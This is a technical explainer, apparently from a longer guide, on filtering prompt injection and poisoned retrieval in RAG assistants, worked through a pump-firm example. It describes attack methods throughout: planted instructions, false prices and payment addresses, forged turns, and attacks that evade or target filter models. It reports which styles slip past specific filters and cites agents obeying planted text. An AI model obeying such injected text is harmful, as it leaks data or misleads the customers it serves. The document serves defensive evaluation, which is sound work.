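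These experiments don't directly show how other instruction-stripping filters handle professional text. Pai suspects that CommandSans would delete formal legal wording and might miss attacks without obvious instructions, but tested neither idea. In Pai's earlier work, Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the professionally worded attacks. That is weak evidence about instruction-stripping filters, because Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful subject matter and caught only 11% of even the openly worded attacks.

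### A false price contains no instruction

Now suppose the intruder changes only the price of the seal.

| | Original page | Poisoned page |
|---|---|---|
| Price given | £18 | £48 |
| Instructions to delete | None | None |
| Price the assistant receives after filtering | £18 | £48 |

Instruction-stripping filters fail when a poisoned page contains a false price but no instructions. Even an ideal filter F returns such a page d′ unchanged, so F(d′) = d′ and the customer gets the wrong price. Training the filter better can't fix this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the false price from a true one.

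Geng and colleagues acknowledge that PISanitizer, by design, can't stop such attacks. They also tested attacks that planted both an instruction and data. The filter removed the instruction and cut attack success from 75% to zero, but it left the planted data in place, and the score on the user's task recovered only to 0.67, compared with 0.76 without an attack. *MetaPI* (2026) warns that PromptArmor may likewise delete a conspicuous instruction but leave a harmful value elsewhere in the text. On the supplier's page, that value could be a false payment address in the contact details.

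#### CEG-RAG: replace suspicious chunks

A defence against false statements has to look for something other than instructions. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-RAG, which uses the reranker, a model that many RAG systems already run after retrieval to reorder the fetched chunks by relevance. A cross-encoder reranker reads the question and a chunk together and scores how relevant the chunk is. CEG-RAG examines the reranker's activations, the numbers it computes internally during scoring.

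1. The reranker processes each fetched chunk with the question, and the software records its activations.
2. A detector judges whether the fetched set as a whole is poisoned, and which chunks are suspicious.
3. If it finds poisoning, the software removes the high-risk chunks and puts others in their place, keeping the total amount of text fixed.
4. The backend model answers from the repaired set.

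The detector uses multi-instance learning, which treats a group of items as one example and also identifies which items in the group are responsible. For the pump firm, the group is the five fetched chunks. If the detector flagged the supplier's chunk, the system would replace the whole chunk, removing the genuine guarantee along with the false price unless a replacement also stated the guarantee.

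On three collections of general questions, the detector caught over 85% of poisoned sets and located over 88.4% of the poisoned chunks, with very few false alarms. Moradi and colleagues report that the defence reduced attack success by 88.74% on average and recovered correct answers.

These are good results against a threat that instruction filters can't address, but the attacks may have been easy to spot. *Through the Stealth Lens*, which introduces another defence against poisoning, points out that existing attacks aren't designed to be stealthy. It also argues that stealth is inherently difficult, because a few poisoned passages can control the answer only if they influence the model more than the harmless passages do. A defender can look for that influence in the attention weights.

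That argument is more convincing when several sources discuss the same fact. If the supplier's page is the only chunk that states the price, it will determine the answer whether the price is true or false, so its strong influence doesn't indicate poisoning. A small edit to a genuine page may also leave little for CEG-RAG to detect, though that needs testing. In this case, the pump firm could more simply look up the price in its own purchasing records.

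### The filter model can be misled too

PromptArmor and DataFilter use language models to read the suspect text, so they share some of the assistant's vulnerability to injected instructions. An attacker can write instructions aimed at the filter as well as the assistant, or use a style of attack that the filter model doesn't detect.

Wang and colleagues measured how much PromptArmor's results depend on the style of attack. They ran it in front of two backend models on SEP, the benchmark that plants questions in ordinary texts.

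| Filter | Attack success with GPT-4o, six attacks | Attack success with Llama 3.1 8B, six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 1.6–4.0% | 1.7–58.5% |
| DataFilter | 1.4–3.4% | 2.4–4.6% |

With Llama as the backend, an attack that told the model to ignore earlier instructions succeeded only 2.1% of the time against PromptArmor. A plain planted question succeeded 21.9% of the time, and one that followed a fake reply succeeded 44.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model behind PromptArmor catches familiar styles of attack. Success rates were low with GPT-4o as the backend, probably largely because GPT-4o ignored many of the instructions that the filter had missed. A firm that tests a filter only with a strong backend model may overestimate the filter until it switches to a cheaper model.

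Filter designs can make the model harder to mislead in several ways. CommandSans limits its model to labeling tokens, while PISanitizer treats its model's obedience to an instruction as the sign of an injection. Two of Geng and colleagues' adaptive attacks addressed PISanitizer's filter model directly and tried to stop it from filtering, but they succeeded only 3% and 0% of the time.

SPILLWAY uses rules instead of a model, so instructions in the retrieved text can't change how it filters. But the rules cover only the patterns that somebody thought of, so an instruction worded differently will pass.

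The pump firm should give the filter model no tools, customer data or passwords, whichever filter it chooses. Then the worst a hijacked filter can do is pass on bad text. With DataFilter, that could include invented text, which a word-by-word check against the original should catch.

### Fixed attacks make filters look better than they are

Most of the figures for filters come from fixed attacks written before the test, but a real attacker who fails can try again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues concluded in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks get past existing defences against prompt injection.

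A later evaluation of DataFilter, in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), compares fixed and adaptive attacks on three groups of AgentDojo tasks.

| Tasks | Fixed attack, no filter | Fixed attack, DataFilter | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 85.4% | 42.4% | 81.9% | 41.0% |
| Workplace chat | 100.0% | 38.1% | 75.2% | 65.7% |
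| Travel | 76.4% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The adaptive attack was weaker than the fixed one against an unprotected agent, so we need to compare each DataFilter column with the column to its left. On the chat tasks, the filter cut the fixed attack's success by 62% but the adaptive attack's by only 13%. On the travel tasks, the cuts were 100% and 36%. On the banking tasks, the filter cut the success of both attacks by about half.

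Adapting the attack doesn't always defeat a filter, and the filter was still better than no defence in every row. But a firm that had tested only the travel tasks with the fixed attack would have believed its protection was perfect. Even the fixed attack succeeded much more often here than the 1.2% that Wang and colleagues reported for AgentDojo, so results can vary widely with the agent and attack. The paper also proposes a competing defence, which gave the researchers some reason to look for DataFilter's weaknesses.

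PISanitizer and SONAR did better in their own adaptive tests. When Jia and colleagues optimised attacks against AlignSentinel, it missed slightly more of them, but the attacks also became much less effective against the backend model. This trade-off is encouraging, but in all three cases the defence's developers also designed the attacks, with limited time and one or two methods.

The pump firm can train or tune its filter on adaptive attacks and pay outsiders to keep attacking it as it changes. Neither will prove that the filter can stop the next attack. The firm would be safer assuming that some planted text will reach the assistant, and having separate software decide whether an order record may leave the company.

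### Failures, replies and gaps

| Failure | Cause | Best reply so far | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes repair steps, contract terms or quoted attacks | Useful and harmful instructions look alike | Judge each instruction against the user's task, as AlignSentinel does | Tests use synthetic data, and a harmful instruction can fit the task |
| A professionally worded attack survives | It reads as a normal business statement | Name the record that settles each decision; score sentences by profession, as PARSE does | PARSE's benefit is statistically uncertain, and nobody has tested it against adaptive attacks |
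| A false price reaches the customer | There is no instruction to delete | Replace suspicious chunks with CEG-RAG, or check the firm's own records | A quiet edit to the only source may leave no signal |
| The filter model misses or obeys planted text | It reads the attacker's words | Use labels or rules, or treat obedience as the signal, as PISanitizer does | Rules miss new wording, and labels can still be wrong |
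| A filter with excellent test results fails in use | The tests used fixed attacks | Train and test with adaptive attacks, and control actions outside the model | No test covers every future attack |

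## How do you measure what filtering does to answer quality?

The pump firm can measure how a filter affects its answers by asking the same questions with the filter off and then on, using the same fetched chunks each time. It should do this once with clean chunks and once with an instruction planted in one of them, for a total of four runs.

### Four runs of the same questions

The results might look like this:

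| Chunks | Filter | Correct answers | Attacks that succeed | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | 80% | – | How good the assistant is to begin with |
| Clean | On | 79% | – | Clean utility with the filter |
| Poisoned | Off | 62% | 30% | The harm an attack does |
| Poisoned | On | 77% | 3% | Utility under attack with the filter |

This filter lowers accuracy by one percentage point when there is no attack. Under attack, it recovers 15 of the 18 points lost. In the earlier example of 20,000 conversations a month, 10 of them with a planted instruction, the filter would cause about 200 extra wrong answers and prevent one or two wrong answers and about three successful attacks. The firm may still find the filter worthwhile if those attacks would have leaked order records.

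The firm should fetch the chunks once and save them, so changes in retrieval don't affect the comparison. The poisoned chunks should keep all their legitimate text, so the right answer is still available. If the filter runs before retrieval finishes, the firm also has to test the whole system, because the filter can change which chunks the model gets.

Testing a defence only under attack can make it look harmless even if it seriously reduces utility when there is no attack. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) found that its defence cut utility without an attack by 28% with one model and 45% with two others. The defended agents did about 10% better under attack than without one, which the paper describes as anomalous.

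### Why attack success misleads on its own

A filter that deletes everything has an attack success rate of 0%, and some published results are close to this case. *MetaPI* adds planted instructions to existing agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. No attack on Terminal-Bench succeeded against CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a complete program before seeing any untrusted text. But the agent also completed none of the tasks and never reached the text that contained the attacks, partly because of how the researchers adapted CaMeL to the benchmark.

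MetaPI therefore gives two figures. If there are N attacks, S of them succeed, and the agent never reaches the planted text in U of them, then

net attack success = S / N

effective attack success = S / (N − U)

On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone and web apps, 1 of 48 attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, for a net rate of 2.1%. But the agent never reached the planted text in 44 cases, so the effective rate is 1 in 4. Four attacks are too few to estimate a rate, but the low net rate isn't good evidence of resistance.

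Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *INFUSE*, a benchmark of 40 command-line tasks and 56 attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of 19 models, at 3.2%, because a cost limit cut its runs short.

Measuring how much bad text gets past a filter can mislead in the same way. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (Ghadamyari and Habibi, 2026) tested a filter that drops whole pages. Two-thirds of the candidate pages for each of 200 questions were fakes written by a model.

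| Where the filter acted | Share of fakes in the text given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92% | 28% |
| On the ten pages already retrieved | 2.5% | 23% |
| On all candidates, before choosing ten | 0.5% | 83% |

The filter kept out nearly all the fakes in both positions. But when it acted on the ten retrieved pages, it left an average of 0.8 pages per question, so the model had almost nothing to answer from.

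Utility under attack doesn't measure whether the attack succeeded. In INFUSE, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs, but the attack also succeeded in 26%. GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as another step in the task. The firm should record both task completion and attack success for every run.

### Damage to text and damage to answers

Measuring retention only requires comparing the filtered text with the original. *Self-Study Reconsidered* measured it as the share of clean characters that survive filtering. It also measured compliance, the share of answers in which the model follows the planted instruction. The study is about models that write training questions and answers from documents, but its filters clean chunks just as they would in RAG.

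Its 17 types of planted instruction differ in strictness, what they require, formatting, and whether they conflict with the user's request. The researchers put each type in the middle of chunks from research papers and patient records, then tested six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Filter | Compliance, average | Compliance, range across models | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 70.5–94.2% | – |
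| Keywords and text patterns | 12.6% | 5.8–18.1% | 100.0% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 22.0% | 18.8–25.1% | 93.0% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 42.5–87.1% | 98.4% |

PromptArmor's high retention is unimpressive here, since a filter that does nothing retains 100%. The keyword filter did best on both measures, but the pump firm shouldn't expect the same result. The filter caught plain override wording most reliably and missed more instructions spread over several lines. It also deletes passages that look like policies, which are probably more common in warranty terms than in research papers.

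The study did not measure whether the answers were still correct, and retention can't be used to judge this because it counts every character equally. Deleting the word "not" from an 1,800-character chunk leaves retention at 99.8% but can reverse a safety warning. Deleting a paragraph about the firm's history might lower retention to 90% without changing any answers.

Comparing the texts still helps explain a wrong answer, because it shows what the filter removed. The firm could also have a program list every number, unit and negative word the filter deleted, for an engineer to read.

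### Scoring the answers

Suppose a customer asks how to descale a pump, and the firm's reference answer is "Add 5 ml of descaler per litre of water and leave it for 30 minutes. The pump must not run."

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Token overlap gives partial credit for shared words, usually as an F1 score. *BOS Summary* (2026) sets out the standard method, which first removes capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". If the answer has a words, the reference has r, and they share s, then precision is s/a, recall is s/r, and

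F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2s / (a + r)

The reference has 19 words after this clean-up. The scores for four possible answers are:

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use 5 ml of descaler for each litre. Leave it for half an hour with the pump switched off." | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| The reference without "not" | 0 | 0.97 | No |
| The reference with 50 ml instead of 5 ml | 0 | 0.95 | No |
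| "Add descaler to the water and leave it for 30 minutes. The pump must not run." | 0 | 0.79 | No, the dose is missing |

The only correct answer gets the lowest F1 score, and the answer that tells the customer to run the pump gets the highest. This matters for testing filters because deleting a word or a number causes these errors. Geng and colleagues use F1 for question answering in PIArena, where the risk of misranking answers is smaller because many of them are short.

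Even short answers can get the wrong score. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists correct answers with an F1 of zero, such as "Second" for "2" and "56,000" for "56000". Removing punctuation before scoring would have fixed the latter. Listing several acceptable answers also helps. In *CLEV* (2025), exact match correctly accepted 62–74% of answers on a test with several references per question, but only 23–34% on a test with one, though the questions also differed.

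BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector hᵢ that reflects its context. The program finds the closest vector h′ⱼ in the other text, using the cosine of the angle between them, and averages the results. In its simplest form, for a text of m tokens,

BERTScore = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)

BERTScore gives many paraphrases a high score, but it barely changes when the numbers do. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a 2% revenue increase and a 20% increase got a similarity of 0.97. BERTScore even gave increases of 4% and 40% a higher similarity (0.976) than increases of 3.56% and 4% (0.964). So the tiny fall in BERTScore that Xie and colleagues found with CanaryRAG doesn't rule out a few answers with wrong doses.

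Another option is to check citation support, or whether the passage cited for each statement supports it. This catches invented facts, but the firm has to check against the original clean passage. If the filter deleted "not", the filtered passage would support the dangerous answer. A false answer can also pass the check if its source is false. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's unfiltered test, 92% of the cited pages were fakes.

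Grading the answers is probably the best way for the pump firm to measure quality. For each question, an engineer lists the facts a correct answer must contain, which here are the dose, the waiting time and the order not to run the pump. A person or a model then checks each answer against the list. An answer that omits or reverses even one fact is marked wrong, however close its wording is to a correct answer.

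#### Can a model do the grading?

Nguyen and colleagues compared model graders with people on whether an agent had obeyed an attack, but not on whether an answer was correct. A single grader, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of the 60 cases in which people said the agent had obeyed. Its agreement with people was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote of three graders from different companies reached 0.92.

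The sample included extra cases on which the three graders had disagreed, so errors were probably more common than usual. Even so, the pump firm should have an engineer grade a hundred or so answers before letting a model grade the rest. The graders shouldn't know whether the filter was on.

### How many questions does the test need?

The firm first has to decide how large a loss in clean utility it would accept. Suppose it wants to rule out a loss of more than two percentage points. Each question scores 1 if the filter makes a correct answer wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong answer correct, and 0 if correctness doesn't change. The loss is the average score across all questions.

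If the filter causes no true loss, the variance of these scores is simply c, the share of answers whose correctness changes. The number of questions needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × c / m²

where m is the largest acceptable loss. The 1.645 gives a one-sided 5% significance level, which means at most a 5% chance of approving a filter whose true loss is two points or more. The 0.842 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of approving a filter that causes no loss. If 6% of answers change,

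n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 930

If the firm asked one set of customers' questions with the filter and a different set without it, the sets would differ in difficulty by chance. At 80% accuracy, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 replaces 0.06 in the formula, and the firm would need about 4,950 questions in each set. Pairing reduces the number of answers to grade from about 9,900 to 1,860.

Suppose 56 of the 930 answers change, with 31 becoming wrong and 25 becoming correct. The observed loss is 0.65 points and the margin of error is 1.32, so the firm can rule out a loss above 1.97 points and approve the filter. If 33 became wrong and 23 correct, the upper limit would be 2.4 points and the filter would fail. The difference wouldn't be statistically significant in that case either, so the lack of a significant difference is not enough to approve a filter.

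Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) report in *SearchInject* that their filter lowered a search-ranking quality score by at most 0.0018, with confidence intervals close to zero. They say this isn't a formal test of equivalence, which requires comparing the interval with an acceptable loss.

The 6% is only an assumption, so the firm should check it with a pilot of perhaps 200 questions. Ghadamyari and Habibi compared answers to 1,000 clean questions with and without their filter, which they added to other defences. With the filter, agreement with the top-voted human answer rose by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 3.6. That interval excludes a two-point loss, at least on this rough measure of correctness. But its width implies that about 13% of the verdicts changed, and at that rate the firm would need about 2,000 questions.

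AgentDojo's 97 tasks are far too few to measure small losses in answer quality. Even if only 6% of results changed, a test of this size could rule out only losses above about six points. The two-point fall that Wang and colleagues reported for DataFilter on this benchmark could easily be chance, but the true loss could also be larger than two points.

### Test documents with legitimate instructions separately

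An average over all questions can hide damage to repair steps and contract terms, the text that filters are most likely to delete by mistake. Suppose 5% of customers' questions depend on such text and the filter spoils a fifth of those answers. Overall quality then falls by one percentage point, and the filter would have about a one in three chance of passing the 930-question test.

Ghadamyari and Habibi report a similar case. They tested their filter, a small model called Kev-4B, at two thresholds, and also tested a large model as a filter. In every row below, other software had already cleaned up hidden text and unusual characters.

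| Page filter | Attack success | Retrieved pages with instructions for people, wrongly dropped | Clean questions with a relevant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | – | 85.6% |
| Kev-4B, threshold 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.2% | 86.2% |
| Kev-4B, threshold 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 18.3% | 86.6% |

Lowering Kev-4B's threshold made it drop more than a quarter of the harmless pages that contained instructions, but the score for clean questions barely changed. Those pages all came from eight templates, so the percentages may be quite different on real manuals.

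The pump firm should put together a few hundred questions whose answers depend on instructions. They could cover repair procedures, warranty conditions, the supplier's directions for making a claim, and articles that quote attacks. With 300 questions, if 6% of answers changed, the firm could rule out a loss above about 3.5 points. It should report this result separately and not let a good overall average make up for a bad result on these questions.

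### MetaPI and INFUSE: the ranking depends on the benchmark

MetaPI tested defences on AppWorld, Terminal-Bench and VitaBench, which simulates customer service for deliveries, shops and travel. For each attack, a model rewrote the planted text up to 12 times based on the agent's responses. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each cell below gives the net attack success rate, then clean utility.

| Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench | Tokens used |
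|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% / 82.5% | 45.9% / 96.0% | 44.4% / 82.2% | 1.0× |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% / 73.6% | 24.7% / 88.8% | 22.2% / 68.9% | 1.1–1.2× |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% / 80.4% | 20.0% / 92.6% | 37.8% / 77.8% | 1.1× |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% / 77.1% | 43.5% / 92.5% | 28.9% / 73.3% | 1.0–1.1× |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% / 78.0% | 43.5% / 90.5% | 35.6% / 82.2% | 1.1–1.2× |
| MELON | 35.4% / 65.1% | 25.9% / 88.5% | 26.7% / 66.7% | 1.7× |
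| DRIFT | 22.9% / 70.5% | 18.8% / 83.7% | 8.9% / 68.9% | 1.4–1.8× |

MELON runs the agent again without the user's task and compares the tool calls from the two runs. DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance, checks each one, and deletes suspected instructions from what the agent reads.

No defence kept attack success low on all three benchmarks with almost no loss of utility. Spotlighting came closest on VitaBench, where it cut attack success from 46% to 20% and lowered clean utility by about three points, but it was the weakest of these defences on Terminal-Bench. Some of the change in ranking between benchmarks may be due to chance, because each benchmark had only 45 to 85 attacks.

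PromptArmor's results changed much more. In the original tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time when a strong model did the filtering, but in MetaPI they succeeded 35–44% of the time. The attacks in MetaPI adapted to the agent's responses, and many presented a false value, such as a new delivery address, as ordinary data. MetaPI also used a different filtering model. On VitaBench, PromptArmor stopped only 2 of the 39 attacks that worked without it and lowered clean utility by 5.5 points.

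Nguyen and colleagues compared defences on a subset of INFUSE, using five models, 20 fixed attacks and the ten tasks on which agents were most vulnerable.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Repeated warnings to ignore instructions in fetched text | 14.3% |
| Markers around fetched text | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing fetched text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
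| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

Putting markers around fetched text, a form of spotlighting, more than halved attack success here but had little effect on attack success in MetaPI's command-line tasks. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks may explain much of this gap.

The warnings' effect on utility under attack varied widely between models. The share of tasks completed rose by 42 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 9 with GPT-4o mini, but fell by 17 with Gemma 3 12B. Some runs with and without a defence covered different tasks, so these aren't clean paired comparisons.

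Neither benchmark completes the four-run design for its defences. MetaPI's main results include clean utility but not utility under attack. INFUSE ran no clean tasks with a defence switched on, so it can't show how much the warnings would reduce utility in normal use.

The comparison also has to use the same backend model. In MetaPI, Meta-SecAlign's clean utility on AppWorld was 22.9%, compared with 82.5% for the undefended agent. But Meta-SecAlign ran on a small Llama model and the undefended agent on DeepSeek, so the weaker model could account for much of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues compared Meta-SecAlign with the Llama models it came from and found that it cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% for the small version and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the large one.

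The US standards agency NIST recommends continually expanding shared tests of agent hijacking and adapting attacks to new defences. The pump firm can use public benchmarks to choose two or three filters to try, but it can only find out what those filters do to its answers by testing them on its own questions and documents.

### Repeated runs, delay and cost

Language models can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. MetaPI reports figures from single runs and cites this variation as the main reason results differ between runs.

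The firm can measure the variation between runs by running the unfiltered assistant twice. If 4% of answers switch between correct and incorrect across two identical runs, most of a 6% change after adding the filter is probably noise. Running each question three times in each condition and averaging the results reduces this noise. The three runs still count as one question, because they share the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues likewise treat the four attack results for each query as one unit.

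Grading adds noise too. When Nguyen and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini twice on the same 388 records, it gave the same verdict only 90.2% of the time. If grading alone made 10% of results appear to change, the firm would need about 1,550 questions instead of 930. Software can remove some of this noise by giving identical answers the same grade.

Delay and cost should be reported alongside accuracy. Kev-4B took 76 milliseconds per page and cost about $0.015 per 1,000 pages, while Llama 3.3 70B took 1.15 seconds and cost about $0.15. At those rates, filtering the pump firm's 100,000 chunks a month would cost about $1.50 with Kev-4B or $15 with Llama, so delay matters more than price. The firm should report response times for the slowest 5% of replies as well as for the typical reply, since an average can hide long waits.

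Running the tests is affordable. Generating the attacks and running all the defences in MetaPI's main results cost about $152 in model fees. The pump firm's four runs of 930 questions each would produce 3,720 answers. Checking the grades by hand would probably cost more than generating the answers, but the firm can reuse the questions and reference facts whenever it changes the filter or the backend model.

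## How do the two defences work together, and what should follow an alarm?

A filter and a set of canary strings can make up for some of each other's failures. If the filter deletes the planted sentence from the supplier's page, the assistant never reads it. If the filter misses the sentence and the assistant copies out the manual, the strings in the manual can still expose the leak. The pump firm can run both defences on every question, but the order in which it runs them matters.

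### One question through the whole system

When a customer asks whether a worn seal is under warranty, the firm's software could take these steps:

1. Fetch the five chunks and save an exact copy of each, with its source and the time.
2. Filter the chunks and save whatever the filter deletes.
3. Add fresh canary strings to the filtered chunks.
4. Send the question and the marked chunks to the backend model, and hold its reply and any tool calls.
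5. Search the reply and the tool calls for the strings, and check where each email or web request would go.
6. Release whatever passes, and log the result with the saved chunks.

If the model looks up the customer's order in step 4, the result is new text that an outsider may have influenced, so the software should save, filter and mark it too before the model reads it.

Suppose the intruder words the planted sentence so that the filter misses it. If the assistant obeys by emailing passages from the manual, the string search should catch them. If it emails only the customer's name and address, the destination check has to stop the email. A false statement that the guarantee has expired would pass every step.

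The text the filter deleted is also useful in step 5. If it contained an outside address and the assistant then tries to email that address, another copy of the instruction has probably got past the filter. Searching for such addresses takes almost no effort.

Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence. Xie and colleagues leave combining CanaryRAG with other defences to future work.

### Why the strings go in after the filter

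If the firm adds canary strings before filtering, a filter that rewrites its input, such as DataFilter or PARSE, might drop them as meaningless text. The search in step 5 would then find nothing even if the manual had leaked. With CanaryRAG, the missing strings would also set off the probe alarm on harmless questions.

*Who Owns This Agent?* describes a way to trace an AI agent to the person running it, in which the model's provider searches its logs for a marker the agent has read. The paper also measured how often markers survive processing. The best-placed markers survived almost all ordinary programs for extracting text from web pages, and more than 60% of the time when a language model did the extracting.

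The researchers also had an agent attempt 15 web security exercises while a small language model cleaned up each page before the agent read it. One version of this input filter removed tracking identifiers in general, and the other looked specifically for canary strings. Both were instructed to keep anything the site needed to function.

| | No filter | Removes identifiers | Looks for canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
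| Exercises solved | 46% | 27% | 9% |
| Markers surviving in file names | 100% | 90% | 77% |
| Markers surviving in visible text | 100% | 87% | 70% |
| Markers surviving in metadata tags | 100% | 24% | 62% |

The general filter removed about three-quarters of the markers in metadata tags, even though it had no information about their purpose. Markers that looked like part of the content survived much more often.

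The solve rates are noisy. In related runs with marked pages and no filter, they ranged from 21% to 50%, so the fall to 27% could be partly chance. The fall to 9% is harder to attribute to chance. These filters imitate a dishonest operator trying to avoid being traced, so the rates don't predict how an instruction-stripping filter would affect the pump firm's answers. They are still a reason for caution about letting a small model rewrite every page, even when it is told to preserve what matters.

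Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, hid marks in documents to detect when a thief uploads stolen ones to an AI service. Readers can't see the marks. Three of the four kinds use unusual characters, and the fourth hides a code in the word choices of model-generated text. The table gives the share of 100 documents whose mark survived.

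| Processing | Unusual spaces | Zero-width characters | Look-alike letters | Word choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simplifying characters (NFKC) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting invisible formatting characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Deleting everything outside basic ASCII | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
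| Paraphrasing by a model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Filters use several of these operations to uncover disguised instructions, so a firm that cleans up characters shouldn't rely on invisible marks. A string of ordinary letters and digits should survive everything in the table except paraphrasing.

Raz and colleagues also found that the order of operations could determine whether a mark survived. Documents with three kinds of mark, including word choices, remained identifiable 97% of the time after a series of mark-removal steps. Adding unusual spaces as a fourth kind cut this to 0%, because the removal steps deleted those spaces and the decoder for the word choices needs the exact text. When NFKC ran beforehand, it turned the unusual spaces back into ordinary ones, and 96% of the documents remained identifiable.

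Removing marks can damage the text. Raz and colleagues argue that NFKC can change what computer code means, that deleting non-ASCII characters ruins text in many other languages, and that paraphrasing can lose passwords and settings. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the damage.

*Who Owns This Agent?* tested marks designed to survive paraphrasing because they were based on meaning, such as a particular combination of a page's purpose, layout and style. The detector recognised 96% of marked web pages after a model had reworded them, but it also matched 10.6% of unmarked pages. An investigator searching a few minutes of logs may accept that many false matches, but the pump firm couldn't use an alarm that went off on about one in ten harmless questions.

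The firm may still want canary strings in its stored documents to identify stolen copies. Since it knows the exact strings, its software can remove them before filtering and add new ones afterwards.

### SPILLWAY: a filter and a check on where actions go

*SPILLWAY* pairs its rule-based filter with a separate check on the targets of actions, such as the recipient of an email or the account for a payment. It is a tested example of a filter and a later check that share information, although it doesn't use canary strings.

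The check relies on the difference between typed fields and free text. An order system returns records with labelled fields, so software can tell that a value is the customer's email address. The body of a web page is free text, where an intruder can write any address. Let N be the targets of a proposed action that appear in tool output but not in the user's request. Let I be the addresses and accounts in typed fields from tools that only read data, and W the values that appear in free text. The basic rule allows the action if

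N ⊆ I and N ∩ W = ∅

If the action fails this test, a fixed rule can allow it in some cases, such as when the user directed the agent to the source of the address. Otherwise a local language model, the judge, may allow it. But the software never asks the judge about a target that appears in text the filter deleted.

| Address the assistant wants to email | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
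| One the customer typed | The customer's request | Allowed |
| The warehouse | A typed field in the order record | Allowed |
| The supplier's real claims desk | A typed field and the supplier's page | A rule or the judge has to allow it |
| A claims address the intruder altered | Only the supplier's page, in a sentence the filter kept | A rule or the judge might allow it |
| The address in the planted sentence | Only text the filter deleted | Refused without asking the judge |

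The case in the fourth row remains a weakness, because the altered address looks reasonable when a customer has asked the assistant to submit a claim. The pump firm's chunks are all free text, so the firm would also need a tool that returns supplier contacts as records.

With SPILLWAY, none of 2,847 standard attacks on AgentDojo redirected an action to the attacker's target, across three models and four groups of tasks. With no defence, an average of 30.5% succeeded. SPILLWAY lowered average clean utility only from 54.0% to 52.2%, and it added less than half a second per task in timing tests on one of the models.

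#### What each part contributes

The developers tested reduced versions of the system on Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three models. Without the filter or the judge, the target check stopped every attack. Adding the judge but not the filter made the system less safe. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the judge approved a payment to the attacker's account. It also approved an attacker's address as a meeting participant.

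Adding the filter to the target check didn't improve security in this test, since the check had already stopped every attack. The filter did raise the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 18% to 29% for workplace chat and from 24% to 34% for travel, because an agent that hasn't read the planted instruction doesn't waste effort trying to follow it.

| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Completed under attack, no defence | Completed, check and filter | Completed, with the judge too |
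|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 18% | 40% | 38% | 43% |
| Workplace chat | 45% | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Travel | 23% | 23% | 34% | 34% |
| Email and calendar | 2% | 43% | 41% | 38% |

No attacks succeeded in either of the last two columns. But the full system completed far fewer chat tasks than the undefended agent, and its average across the four groups was about a point lower. The judge's contribution is unclear because it seems to help with banking and hurt with email, and because the two columns come from different software builds. No version had the filter without the target check, so we don't know how many attacks the filter would stop by itself.

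#### How much the rules depend on the benchmark

One of the filter's rules looks for the tags and heading that AgentDojo's standard attack puts around its instructions. Real attackers have no reason to use them, so the filter may be much less helpful outside the benchmark. The target check doesn't depend on an attack's wording, so the absence of successful attacks is more likely to carry over than the gain in completed tasks. But the check needs lists of which tools change things and which inputs name a recipient. The developers wrote these lists for each benchmark, and the pump firm would have to write its own.

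SPILLWAY also did well against other attacks:

- None of 665 attacks that forged a turn of the conversation succeeded, though the filter has a rule for these too.
- None of 389 attacks optimised against another defence succeeded. The developers had used four of them as examples when they added rules; before that, about 1% had succeeded. On 288 attacks that they had kept aside, two succeeded.
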